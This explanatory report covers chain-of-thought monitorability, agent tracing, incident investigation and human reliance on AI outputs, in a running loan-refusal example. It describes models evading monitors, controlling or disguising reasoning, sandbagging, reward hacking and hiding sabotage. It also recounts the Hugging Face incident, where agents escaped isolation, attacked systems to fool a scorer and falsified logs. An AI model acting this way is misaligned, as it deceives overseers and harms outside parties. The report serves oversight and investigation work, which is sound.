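Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then had the models answer from the altered text. In the loan case, a tester could replace "gives no reason for it" with "gives a hospital stay as the reason". If the answer changes to "yes", that sentence mattered, but if it stays "no", something else may have decided the case.

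As Young reports, Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models sometimes reached the correct answer even after the researchers had cut the reasoning short or added errors to it. The reasoning may still have affected the answer in these cases, because the model may have corrected the error, or the remaining sentences may have been enough, as with the two sentences about the missed payment in the bank letter.

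A changed answer is also ambiguous, since it shows that the text mattered but not that the model used the words in their ordinary meaning. Rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning helps to check for steganography, which is information hidden in the exact wording. If the model then does worse, the original wording was probably carrying hidden information.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. The objection is correct, but a reviewer can still use a consistency test to rule out some explanations. If the answer stays the same however the reviewer edits the reasoning, the answer didn't depend on that reasoning. A lender that receives only summaries can't run this editing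 test because it doesn't have the text that the model used.

### The case for reading the reasoning

Most hint tests use questions a model may be able to answer without writing anything down, so they test written reasoning where it is least likely to matter. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud (necessity) from its tendency to do so (propensity), and object that existing tests don't separate the two. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which a planted cue that mainly changed the final answer was harder to detect than an added condition that shaped the intermediate steps. A model could therefore fail to mention a hint such as a professor's opinion and still write down the figures it needs for a long calculation.

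The lender's question about an exception is probably an easy task in this sense, since the model has to compare one letter with one rule. Adding up an applicant's debts from 40 pages of bank statements is harder. An error in the written sums would be a good clue to why the model gave its answer, because the model probably relied on them.

Stated reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can tell from the available evidence what a model did. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two related measures that are easy to compute: legibility, or whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, or whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" beforehand.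 A monitor can act on such a passage even if the rest of the text is incomplete.

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a monitor answer questions about another model's work, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which steps it took or whether it tried to cheat. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of true cases that the monitor detects × share of other cases that it clears

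A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work. On these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Monitorability generally improved as the reasoning got longer.

A model's actions are especially hard to judge when it performs badly on purpose, because its wrong answers look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability. Reasoning can also show whether a model suspects it is in a test. In simulated work tasks, OpenAI found signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are probably minimums, since they exclude any suspicion the model didn't write down.

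Reviewers need to see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, the model was told to hide a forbidden task from monitors. Monitors that saw its actions caught significantly more of the sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning, and a specialised monitor with the full record caught almost all of it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors with the full record also generally did worse with Astra, while those that saw only actions did better.

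OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty. In two of the tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one of these, a cue planted in health questions shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers did mention the cue more often than Sol's, though.

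Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can handle this way may now be about ten times as long, measured by the time a person would need. This weakens the argument from necessity, because tasks that once required written steps may no longer need them. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that fewer tasks would require written steps as models improved.

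OpenAI also tested whether models could control the form of their reasoning, for example by writing it all in lower case while solving a problem. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had earlier presented the lack of this ability as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Astra's ability to control its reasoning on request makes innocent-looking text less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning in normal use.

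When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says its findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the evasion results, but monitorability also fell in tests without that instruction.

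The cause is still unclear, but one possibility is training that rewards the reasoning as well as the result. If an automated grader penalises suspicious passages, a model may learn to omit them and keep the behaviour. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites research in which training against a monitor had this effect. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from the graders that determine rewards, but it has disclosed that graders had access to it in some training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, but it found that the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning anyway.

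Another possible cause is the model's design. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which can do more computation before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. OpenAI is quite confident that no design change explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that does not rule out the design having affected monitorability in other ways. TNW (2026) reported a public dispute over the model between people who co-wrote the 2025 paper. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned of "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

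OpenAI released Astra because its other tests indicated that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The company says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well.

Other developers report similar difficulties. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning "more challenging" to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and not spontaneously disguised. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman compared the three companies' disclosures and found that none publishes all five indicators they recommend, which include access for outside researchers and a set of faithfulness tests. Each company also uses its own tests, so a lender can't use the published results to choose the provider with the most trustworthy reasoning.

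### What stated reasoning is worth as evidence

Suppose an investigator finds the sentence "The officer wants a refusal, so I will leave out the hospital stay" in the full reasoning behind an answer. An intact log proves that the model wrote the sentence. That is enough reason to stop relying on the answer and examine similar cases, but it doesn't prove that the officer's note caused the omission. The investigator can test this by rerunning the model without the note.

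Reasoning that looks damaging can also be a false alarm. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work because the reasoning contained shortcuts that the model had tried and then reversed. Reviewers should therefore compare the reasoning with the final answer or action before concluding that the model did what it wrote.

Clean reasoning, which mentions no such influence, is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often the model discloses what influenced its answers. Suppose the officer's note changes 200 of every 1,000 answers, and the reasoning never cites the note as an influence when it wasn't one. If the model discloses the influence in 70% of those 200 cases, roughly Young's average, 860 answers have clean reasoning, and the note changed 60 of them, or about 7%. If it discloses the influence in only 25%, Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.7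 Sonnet, 950 answers have clean reasoning, and the note changed 150 of them. Seeing clean reasoning then lowers the chance that the note changed the answer only from 20% to about 16%. The disclosure rates come from exam questions, so the lender would have to measure its own.

Reasoning that mentions the right rule doesn't prove that the model followed it. In one subset of the AI Security Institute's simulated security tests, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in its reasoning in every run, but still often attacked targets outside them.

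The decision record should therefore label stated reasoning as text that the model generated, and keep it separate from attributions and test results. A field called "reason for decision" would invite a reader to treat it as established. An invented entry for the question about an exception might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of text | Model-generated reasoning; nobody has verified it as an explanation |
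| Form | Provider's summary; the lender does not have the full text |
| Model | Exact release; medium reasoning effort |
| Text | "The letter confirms a missed payment and gives no reason for it…" |
| On the employee's screen | Yes, from 10:51:02 |
| Influences mentioned | The letter and the exceptions policy |
| Reruns with the officer's note | "No" in 19 of 20 |
| Reruns without the officer's note | "No" in 8 of 20 |

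The summary doesn't show that the officer's note mattered, but the reruns show that it did. If the reasoning is empty, the entry should record that, as it should for a missing confidence figure. The lender should also ask how long the provider keeps the full text, because an investigator might get access to it after a complaint.

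## Reconstructing what an agent did

The lender could test the effect of the officer's note by rerunning one prompt through one model and getting one answer. An agent takes a series of actions, and each can change the conditions for the next. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent combines tools, other agents and outside data while it runs, so the combination that led to an incident may never have existed during testing. Before rerunning anything, an investigator has to find out which actions the agent took, in what order, and what each one passed on.

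### An error that enters at step two

Suppose the refused applicant complains that they paid the missed May 2025 instalment in June 2025. The lender gives the complaint to an agent that can search a payments database, save notes in a memory that lasts between tasks, and hand work to a second agent that writes letters.

| Step | Identifier | Started by | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | A0 | The lender's complaints program | Handle the complaint | Closed |
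| 1 | A1 | A0 | Read the complaint | "Paid in June 2025" |
| 2 | A2 | A0 | Search the database for payments in June 2024 | No payment found |
| 3 | A3 | A0 | Save a note in memory | "Applicant never paid the missed instalment" |
| 4 | A4 | A0 | Hand the case to the letter-writing agent | Accepted |
| 5 | A5 | A4 | Read the note and send a letter | "Our records show that you never paid" |

The agent searched the wrong year at step 2, but the search ran without reporting an error. The mistake became visible only in the letter. Someone who had only the second agent's log would see that agent write a false statement and might blame it, although it had repeated the note correctly.

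Each row of the table is a span, the record of one operation. A span has its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. All the spans from one task form a trace and share a trace identifier, which links them the way the shared identifier links the entries in a decision record. If the letter-writing agent's software drops the trace identifier, the investigator gets two unconnected traces.

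OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source standard for recording software operations. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes its conventions for generative AI as a common format for spans covering model calls, agents and tool use. A shared format lets one program display traces from several products, but it doesn't guarantee that the entries mean the same thing. One product might record a failed search and its retry as two spans, and another as one. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for explicit definitions of terms such as "delegation", and for rules on versioning the formats when they change. The lender should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

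Parent links are also limited because they show which operation started another, but not where the second one got its information. Following them back from the letter leads from A5 to A4 to A0 and misses the faulty search. To find that search, the investigator has to identify the note that A5 read, the step that wrote the note, and the search result the note was based on. The trace therefore needs the inputs and outputs of every step. It should also record the exact version of each memory entry the agent reads, since the agent may correct its note after the letter has gone out.

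To test whether step 2 caused the false statement, the investigator can then keep step 1, replace "no payment found" with the payment from June 2025, and rerun the later steps several times with the sending of letters switched off. DoVer, a method described by Wang and colleagues, works this way, changing a suspected message or plan and rerunning what follows. They found that most methods for locating an agent's error only infer it from the recorded run, which can identify a plausible source but can't show that correcting it would have changed the outcome. Reruns aren't always possible, because some actions are irreversible and some outside systems will have changed.

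### What investigators need

The trace shows that the agent searched the wrong year, but not why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which looks for a chain of causes leading from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They divide the possible causes into three kinds:

- System factors are the same wherever the agent works. They include its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
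- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. The table applies this to the wrong-year error.

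| Possible cause | Kind | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the date in the complaint | Cognitive error | Activity log: the text the model received, its stated reasoning and its search request |
| The database assumes 2024 if a request gives no year | Contextual factor | Tool information: documentation, version and the request as it arrived |
| The scaffolding told the model that the current year was 2024 | System factor | System documentation: the prompt template and the code that fills in the date |

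More than one of these could be true, and each suggests a different repair. A lender with only activity logs might replace the model when the fault was in the database. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example of a customer-service agent that sometimes offers only generic advice because a limit on requests has cut it off from the customer's order history. An investigator who saw the conversation but had no record of the limit could easily mistake this for carelessness by the model.

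Even full access to a system may not reveal why it failed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected but wasn't certain that the problem came from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. The distinction matters because the most useful evidence is often sensitive. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out material such as an agent's chain of thought.

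Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry about what a report should contain after an attack on an agent. They want it to include the message history, the connected systems and the state of the agent's memory, with each read and write, because an attacker can plant false information in memory. They also want the versions of the agent's tools, the messages between agents and a record of delegation that shows who gave each agent authority to act and where that authority passed from one system to another. In the loan case, the complaints team may have authorised the first agent to send letters without anyone deciding whether it could pass that permission to the second.

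The report should cover the agent's actual and potential levels of autonomy. A lender's policy might require an employee to approve every letter, while the software sends any letter that waits more than an hour. If a letter sent this way contained a false statement, an investigator who had only the policy would think an employee had approved it.

These recommendations are expert opinion, not a tested standard, and the paper's contributors did not necessarily endorse every part. Some experts warned that detailed reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. The paper does not settle whether a report should help others reproduce an incident or provide evidence for legal proceedings. A court may want proof of who handled the log, while an engineer may need only an unsigned copy that runs.

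Logs may also be deleted too soon. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because an attacker can build up false memories gradually. If someone planted a false note in the memory of the lender's agent in January and the agent first acted on it in October, a lender that kept logs for only six months would have lost the evidence of who wrote the note.

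### What existing logs leave out

Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, published between 2024 and August 2026, and compared 16 approaches to recording them. Most of these capture individual model and tool calls well. The survey's discussion identifies far fewer that record the other information an investigator would want:

| Information or method | Approaches identified, out of 16 |
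|---|---|
| Communication between agents or system components | 5 |
| Interception of actions at a boundary outside the agent's own software | 4 |
| Permissions that governed an action | 3 |
| Reasoning that the agent stated explicitly | 2 |
| Both interception and detailed records from inside the agent's software | 2 |

The counts describe published research and may not match commercial practice, because the survey excluded most industry documentation. The gaps are still plausible, because software can record a tool call as it happens, but someone has to design a way to attach the permission or reason for the call.

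Later analysis can't fully replace information that was never logged. One tool in the survey, Watson, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is another program's inference. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling which parts of a record somebody observed directly and which parts software summarised or inferred. Without such labels, an investigator of the false letter might mistake "agent assumed the complaint concerned 2024" for the agent's own words.

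They also warn that a trace can contain thousands of entries and still lack the one needed to answer a particular question. To find out what an organisation can safely leave out, they suggest removing one type of entry at a time and checking whether analysts can still reach the right conclusion.

### Comparing the agent's account with its actions

Vispute and Kadam of Oracle propose an Agent Execution Record to capture both an agent's actions and the reasons for them. At every step, the agent fills in fields for its intent, observation and inference. The record also holds each version of the agent's plan, the steps that support its conclusion, the explanations it rejected and the chain of authority behind the task.

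They argue for asking the agent at the time because identical actions can have different reasons. In their example, an agent diagnosing a database failure checks the same component in two runs. Both runs leave the same tool calls in the log, but in one the agent is working through a checklist, and in the other it is following up on an error message that led it to that component.

The obvious objection is that the agent writes these reasons itself, and stated reasoning is often incomplete. Vispute and Kadam accept this and add a check on the part of the record that other software can verify:

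1. Three programs outside the agent's control record its actions. One copies the messages between the agent and its tools, another logs the commands it runs, and the last watches for changes to files. The agent can't write to these logs.
2. After the task, a further program called a reconciler compares the agent's account with the three logs.
3. It looks for actions the agent left out, actions it reported but never took, and differences in the tool used or the input sent.
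4. It calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on measures such as the share of matching calls and the rates of hidden and invented ones.

Comparing the agent's account with its intercepted requests can expose errors that the account alone doesn't show. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. In the loan case, the reconciler would detect a mismatch if the agent reported searching June 2025 but the intercepted request contained June 2024.

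However, if the agent accurately reported that it had searched June 2024, the two records would agree and the score would be perfect, even though the letter was false. A high score can also hide a serious mismatch. If an agent makes 50 calls and misreports only the one that sent the letter, 98% of its calls match. An investigator should therefore see the list of mismatches as well as the score.

The proposal has had very little testing. Vispute and Kadam have built a reference version and begun a preliminary deployment on one fault-diagnosis agent, but they report no fidelity scores. Their planned tests include having experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps. From a stylised example, they estimate that a ten-step task needs 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 kilobytes for a common method that repeatedly saves the agent's whole state. They describe this estimate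 as motivation for further work.

The record also supports a technique called mock replay, in which a new model repeats an old task using the recorded tool results instead of live systems. This would let the lender check whether the new model draws a better conclusion from the same evidence, without sending any letters. It works less well if the new model searches the correct year, because the record has no result for that search.

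### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented attempt to reconstruct agents' behaviour followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, during internal cybersecurity tests, several of the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model the company had not intended to release. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

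OpenAI also gave access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on two sources. The first was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and full reasoning from a single run.

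Getting a reasonably complete set of records took three visits. The researchers had planned only the first. They returned a week later to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again in mid-August, when OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts because the researchers' draft had noted gaps. An outside investigator who stopped after the first visit would have relied on a narrower set chosen by the company under investigation.

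Three people couldn't read all of this in six days. Reading the messages and files alone, at 30 seconds each, would take one person almost 15 working weeks, and the transcripts were extremely long. So the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used software to sort the messages into categories. They also reconstructed the times, which may contain small errors. They estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that, by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files related to it.

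Some questions were answered from a sample. In nine of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work that came, directly or through other agents, from one coordinating agent. The true share of runs could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%, so the sample is good evidence that the coordinator's influence was widespread but gives only a rough estimate of how widespread.

The researchers also had to learn the agents' vocabulary. They first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and discovered only on their last visit that it usually meant a particular agent. A search for the word would have found every relevant message under either reading, but an investigator would have built a quite different account from those messages.

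### Inferring the agents' motive

In July, after Hugging Face published its own technical account, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching the company's datasets for answers to the test. A month later, METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether an agent had passed.

The sequence of events supports METR's reading. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, but within hours of setting up the board they had found a way to produce the expected answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. Knowing how the scorer worked might have solved that problem, but more answers would not have. More and more of their messages were then about ways to fool the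 scorer, and the attack grew out of those joint projects.

The messages, the agents' stated reasoning and the order of events all fit the same explanation, which makes this stronger evidence than the stated reasoning alone. The transcripts also help show how the agents viewed their actions, which Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own systems. METR gives examples of agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, whereas Fortune suggested that the models might not have considered their work to be cheating.

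METR is still right to use cautious wording. "Primarily" describes the group, so some of the 700 agents may have acted for other reasons. The researchers also marked in the report where they were unsure what a passage of reasoning meant.

### What the investigation could not establish

The data lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity, partly because the agents had also used other message boards. The researchers don't know why so many runs ended early on 12 July, which shows that even a company's detailed records of its own test can leave out fairly basic facts.

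Agents had studied how to change their own records, and METR found successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsifications it found were small, but it may have missed others. Tamper-evident storage can't expose entries that were false when they were recorded. Logs collected outside the agent's reach, as Vispute and Kadam propose, are more useful here, although their paper reports no test against an agent that is trying to evade them.

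The investigation's terms also excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

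OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says it marked every removal that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust because they can't inspect the transcripts. METR did not accept payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

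The two August reports do not fully confirm each other either. OpenAI's report draws partly on METR's work, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

### AI systems that read logs

METR's use of AI readers was probably unavoidable, and other investigators will face the same choice as agents produce longer records. How much the AI readers' errors matter depends on the question. Suppose a program sorts 70,000 messages into "about the attack" and "other", and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. If 60% of the messages are about the attack, it will label 59% that way. The errors largely cancel out, so the estimate is good enough for most purposes.

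Suppose an investigator wants to find the 70 messages in which agents discuss deleting evidence. With the same accuracy, the program finds about 67 of them but also flags almost 3,500 others. Fewer than one in 50 flagged messages is relevant, and somebody still has to read them all. A summary that quoted a few flagged messages nobody had checked could easily describe something that never happened.

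Errors may also be systematic. METR's program was especially poor at telling attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so METR merged the two categories in its chart. This was sensible, but it means the chart doesn't show how much effort went into each. The agents also expected an AI system to read their transcripts and looked for ways to mislead it, which is a good reason not to rely on an AI reader alone.

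Investigators may be tempted to discard material from long logs before they know what matters. Wang and colleagues found that many analysis methods first select the parts of a trace that look relevant, and that later stages can't recover the evidence this removes. In the complaint example, a program that kept only failed operations would drop step 2, because the search reported no fault.

The lender can reduce these risks by requiring every statement in an AI-written summary to link to the spans that support it. A person should check every statement on which a decision depends, along with a random sample of the other statements and of the spans that the program judged irrelevant. The lender should also keep the original log with the summary.

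Automatically monitoring agents while they run has similar problems. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that large numbers of alerts create a heavy workload for the people who check them. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The applicant who receives the false letter might be the first to notice the error, so the lender needs an easy way to connect a complaint to the trace.

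### Records held by different companies

OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face held the records of what happened on its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its own models were responsible for the attack.

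Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since the signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build on someone else's model, so that none of them sees everything. Even a complaint about one letter could involve four organisations: the lender, the seller of the agent, the provider of the language model and the company that runs the payments database. The database company might have the exact search request, while only the model provider has the full reasoning that led to it.

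The lender can settle much of this in advance by contract. The contracts should state who records each kind of step, how long they keep the records, who may see them after an incident and how quickly they must supply them. Every company should also store the lender's trace identifier with its own log entries. The lender could route all requests to outside tools through a gateway it controls, a method that appears in Wang and colleagues' survey. It would then have a copy of each request and result even if a supplier refused to cooperate or had deleted its logs.

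These arrangements work only between companies that expect to deal with each other. Hugging Face had no contract to receive traces from the agents that attacked it. Without one, investigators have to match times, accounts and network addresses, and may not know whom to ask for the traces. The affected company should preserve its own logs as soon as it notices something wrong, because the company holding the rest of the evidence may not yet know it was involved.

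## What reviewers do with the information they are shown

The employee who confirmed the loan refusal spent 48 seconds on it and saw the 23%, the 20% threshold and a summary of half the bank letter. Better logs would help someone investigate the refusal a year later, but they could have changed the decision only if the employee had seen the logged information on the screen and used it well. In experiments with reviewers, extra information often does not improve decisions, and some kinds make people more likely to accept a system's mistakes.

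### How researchers measure reliance

Underreliance is the opposite of overreliance on wrong outputs. It occurs when a reviewer gets a case wrong by ignoring or rejecting a correct output. How often people agree with a system measures neither problem, because frequent agreement may only mean that the system is usually right.

One way to measure overreliance is to compare people who see the AI's output with people who don't. Suppose 100 of the lender's summaries leave out something important. Employees who read only the letters misjudge 30 of these cases, and those who also see the summaries misjudge 45. Overreliance then accounts for about 15 errors, because the other 30 would probably have happened anyway.

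Researchers can also record each person's judgment before and after the AI's answer appears. They then count how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one (overreliance) and how often people keep a wrong answer when the AI offers a right one (underreliance). This shows which decisions changed, but having to answer first may alter how people use the AI.

### Nine displays for checking facts

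*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared people and an AI system at fact-checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The people were crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The AI system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

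The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, or about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences.

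They then tested nine displays of the AI's work, each on a separate group of workers, and a tenth group worked without help. The table gives the results on the 280 uncertain sentences for six of the displays.

| Display | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
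| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than no help |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The fuller displays helped more when the AI was right but caused overreliance when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. Showing only the verdict did no statistically clear harm. Jain and colleagues suggest that search results and quotations can still be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

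The benefit of the evidence display is less certain than the table suggests. Its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for the nine comparisons made. The unassisted figures are also slightly inconsistent. Weighting 71.3% and 61.5% by the number of sentences of each kind gives about 67%, not 69.3%, so the improvement may be closer to four points than six.

Another 264 workers used the evidence display on the uncertain sentences, and their majority verdicts raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, but people from earlier rounds could take part again and may have improved with practice. In a later round, workers without any display brought the combined system to 90.3%, so practice might explain about half of the two-point gain.

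In that later round, individual workers' unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer gave them a significant benefit, and the display with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. This round matters most to a lender with experienced staff, because an employee who has read bank letters for ten years may have more in common with these practised workers than with the beginners.

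### Two candidate answers

Routing uncertain cases to people works less well if they find the same cases hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 lay participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing method reached only 69.3%, partly because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions those were, and on the deception questions it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

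The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is less than one question better than the model's own score of 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first answer listed, even when the second was correct.

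Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which seems too strong, since people did no worse on the model's errors than they had alone. But the display mostly helped people adopt answers that the model had got right, and a lender could get those answers from the model without paying a reviewer. The study had little statistical power to detect small gains from routing, and experts might have done better on the specialist questions.

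### Experts who answer first

Quiz players made much better use of AI suggestions in a study by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*. The 23 players had years of competitive experience and formed nine teams. For each question in the main part of the experiment, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer.

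The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Overreliance occurred in 1.7% of the cases where it was possible, and underreliance in 3.9%. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong first answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. The teams treated the agreement as confirmation, although the other agent had the right answer.

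Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is a correlation, because the agents wrote their own explanations and the ones that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players were also drawn to explanations containing quotations, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right, so a quotation can persuade a reviewer without supporting the claim.

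Confidence scores were of little use for choosing between answers. Teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on the scores. The agents came from different developers, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. A lender would create the same problem by putting a credit score and a language model's stated confidence side by side.

### Rejecting a confident accusation

A high confidence score can also make people less willing to follow an AI system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 lay participants judge whether written statements about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI model on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants were told that the model was accurate either 54% or 89% of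 the time, then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

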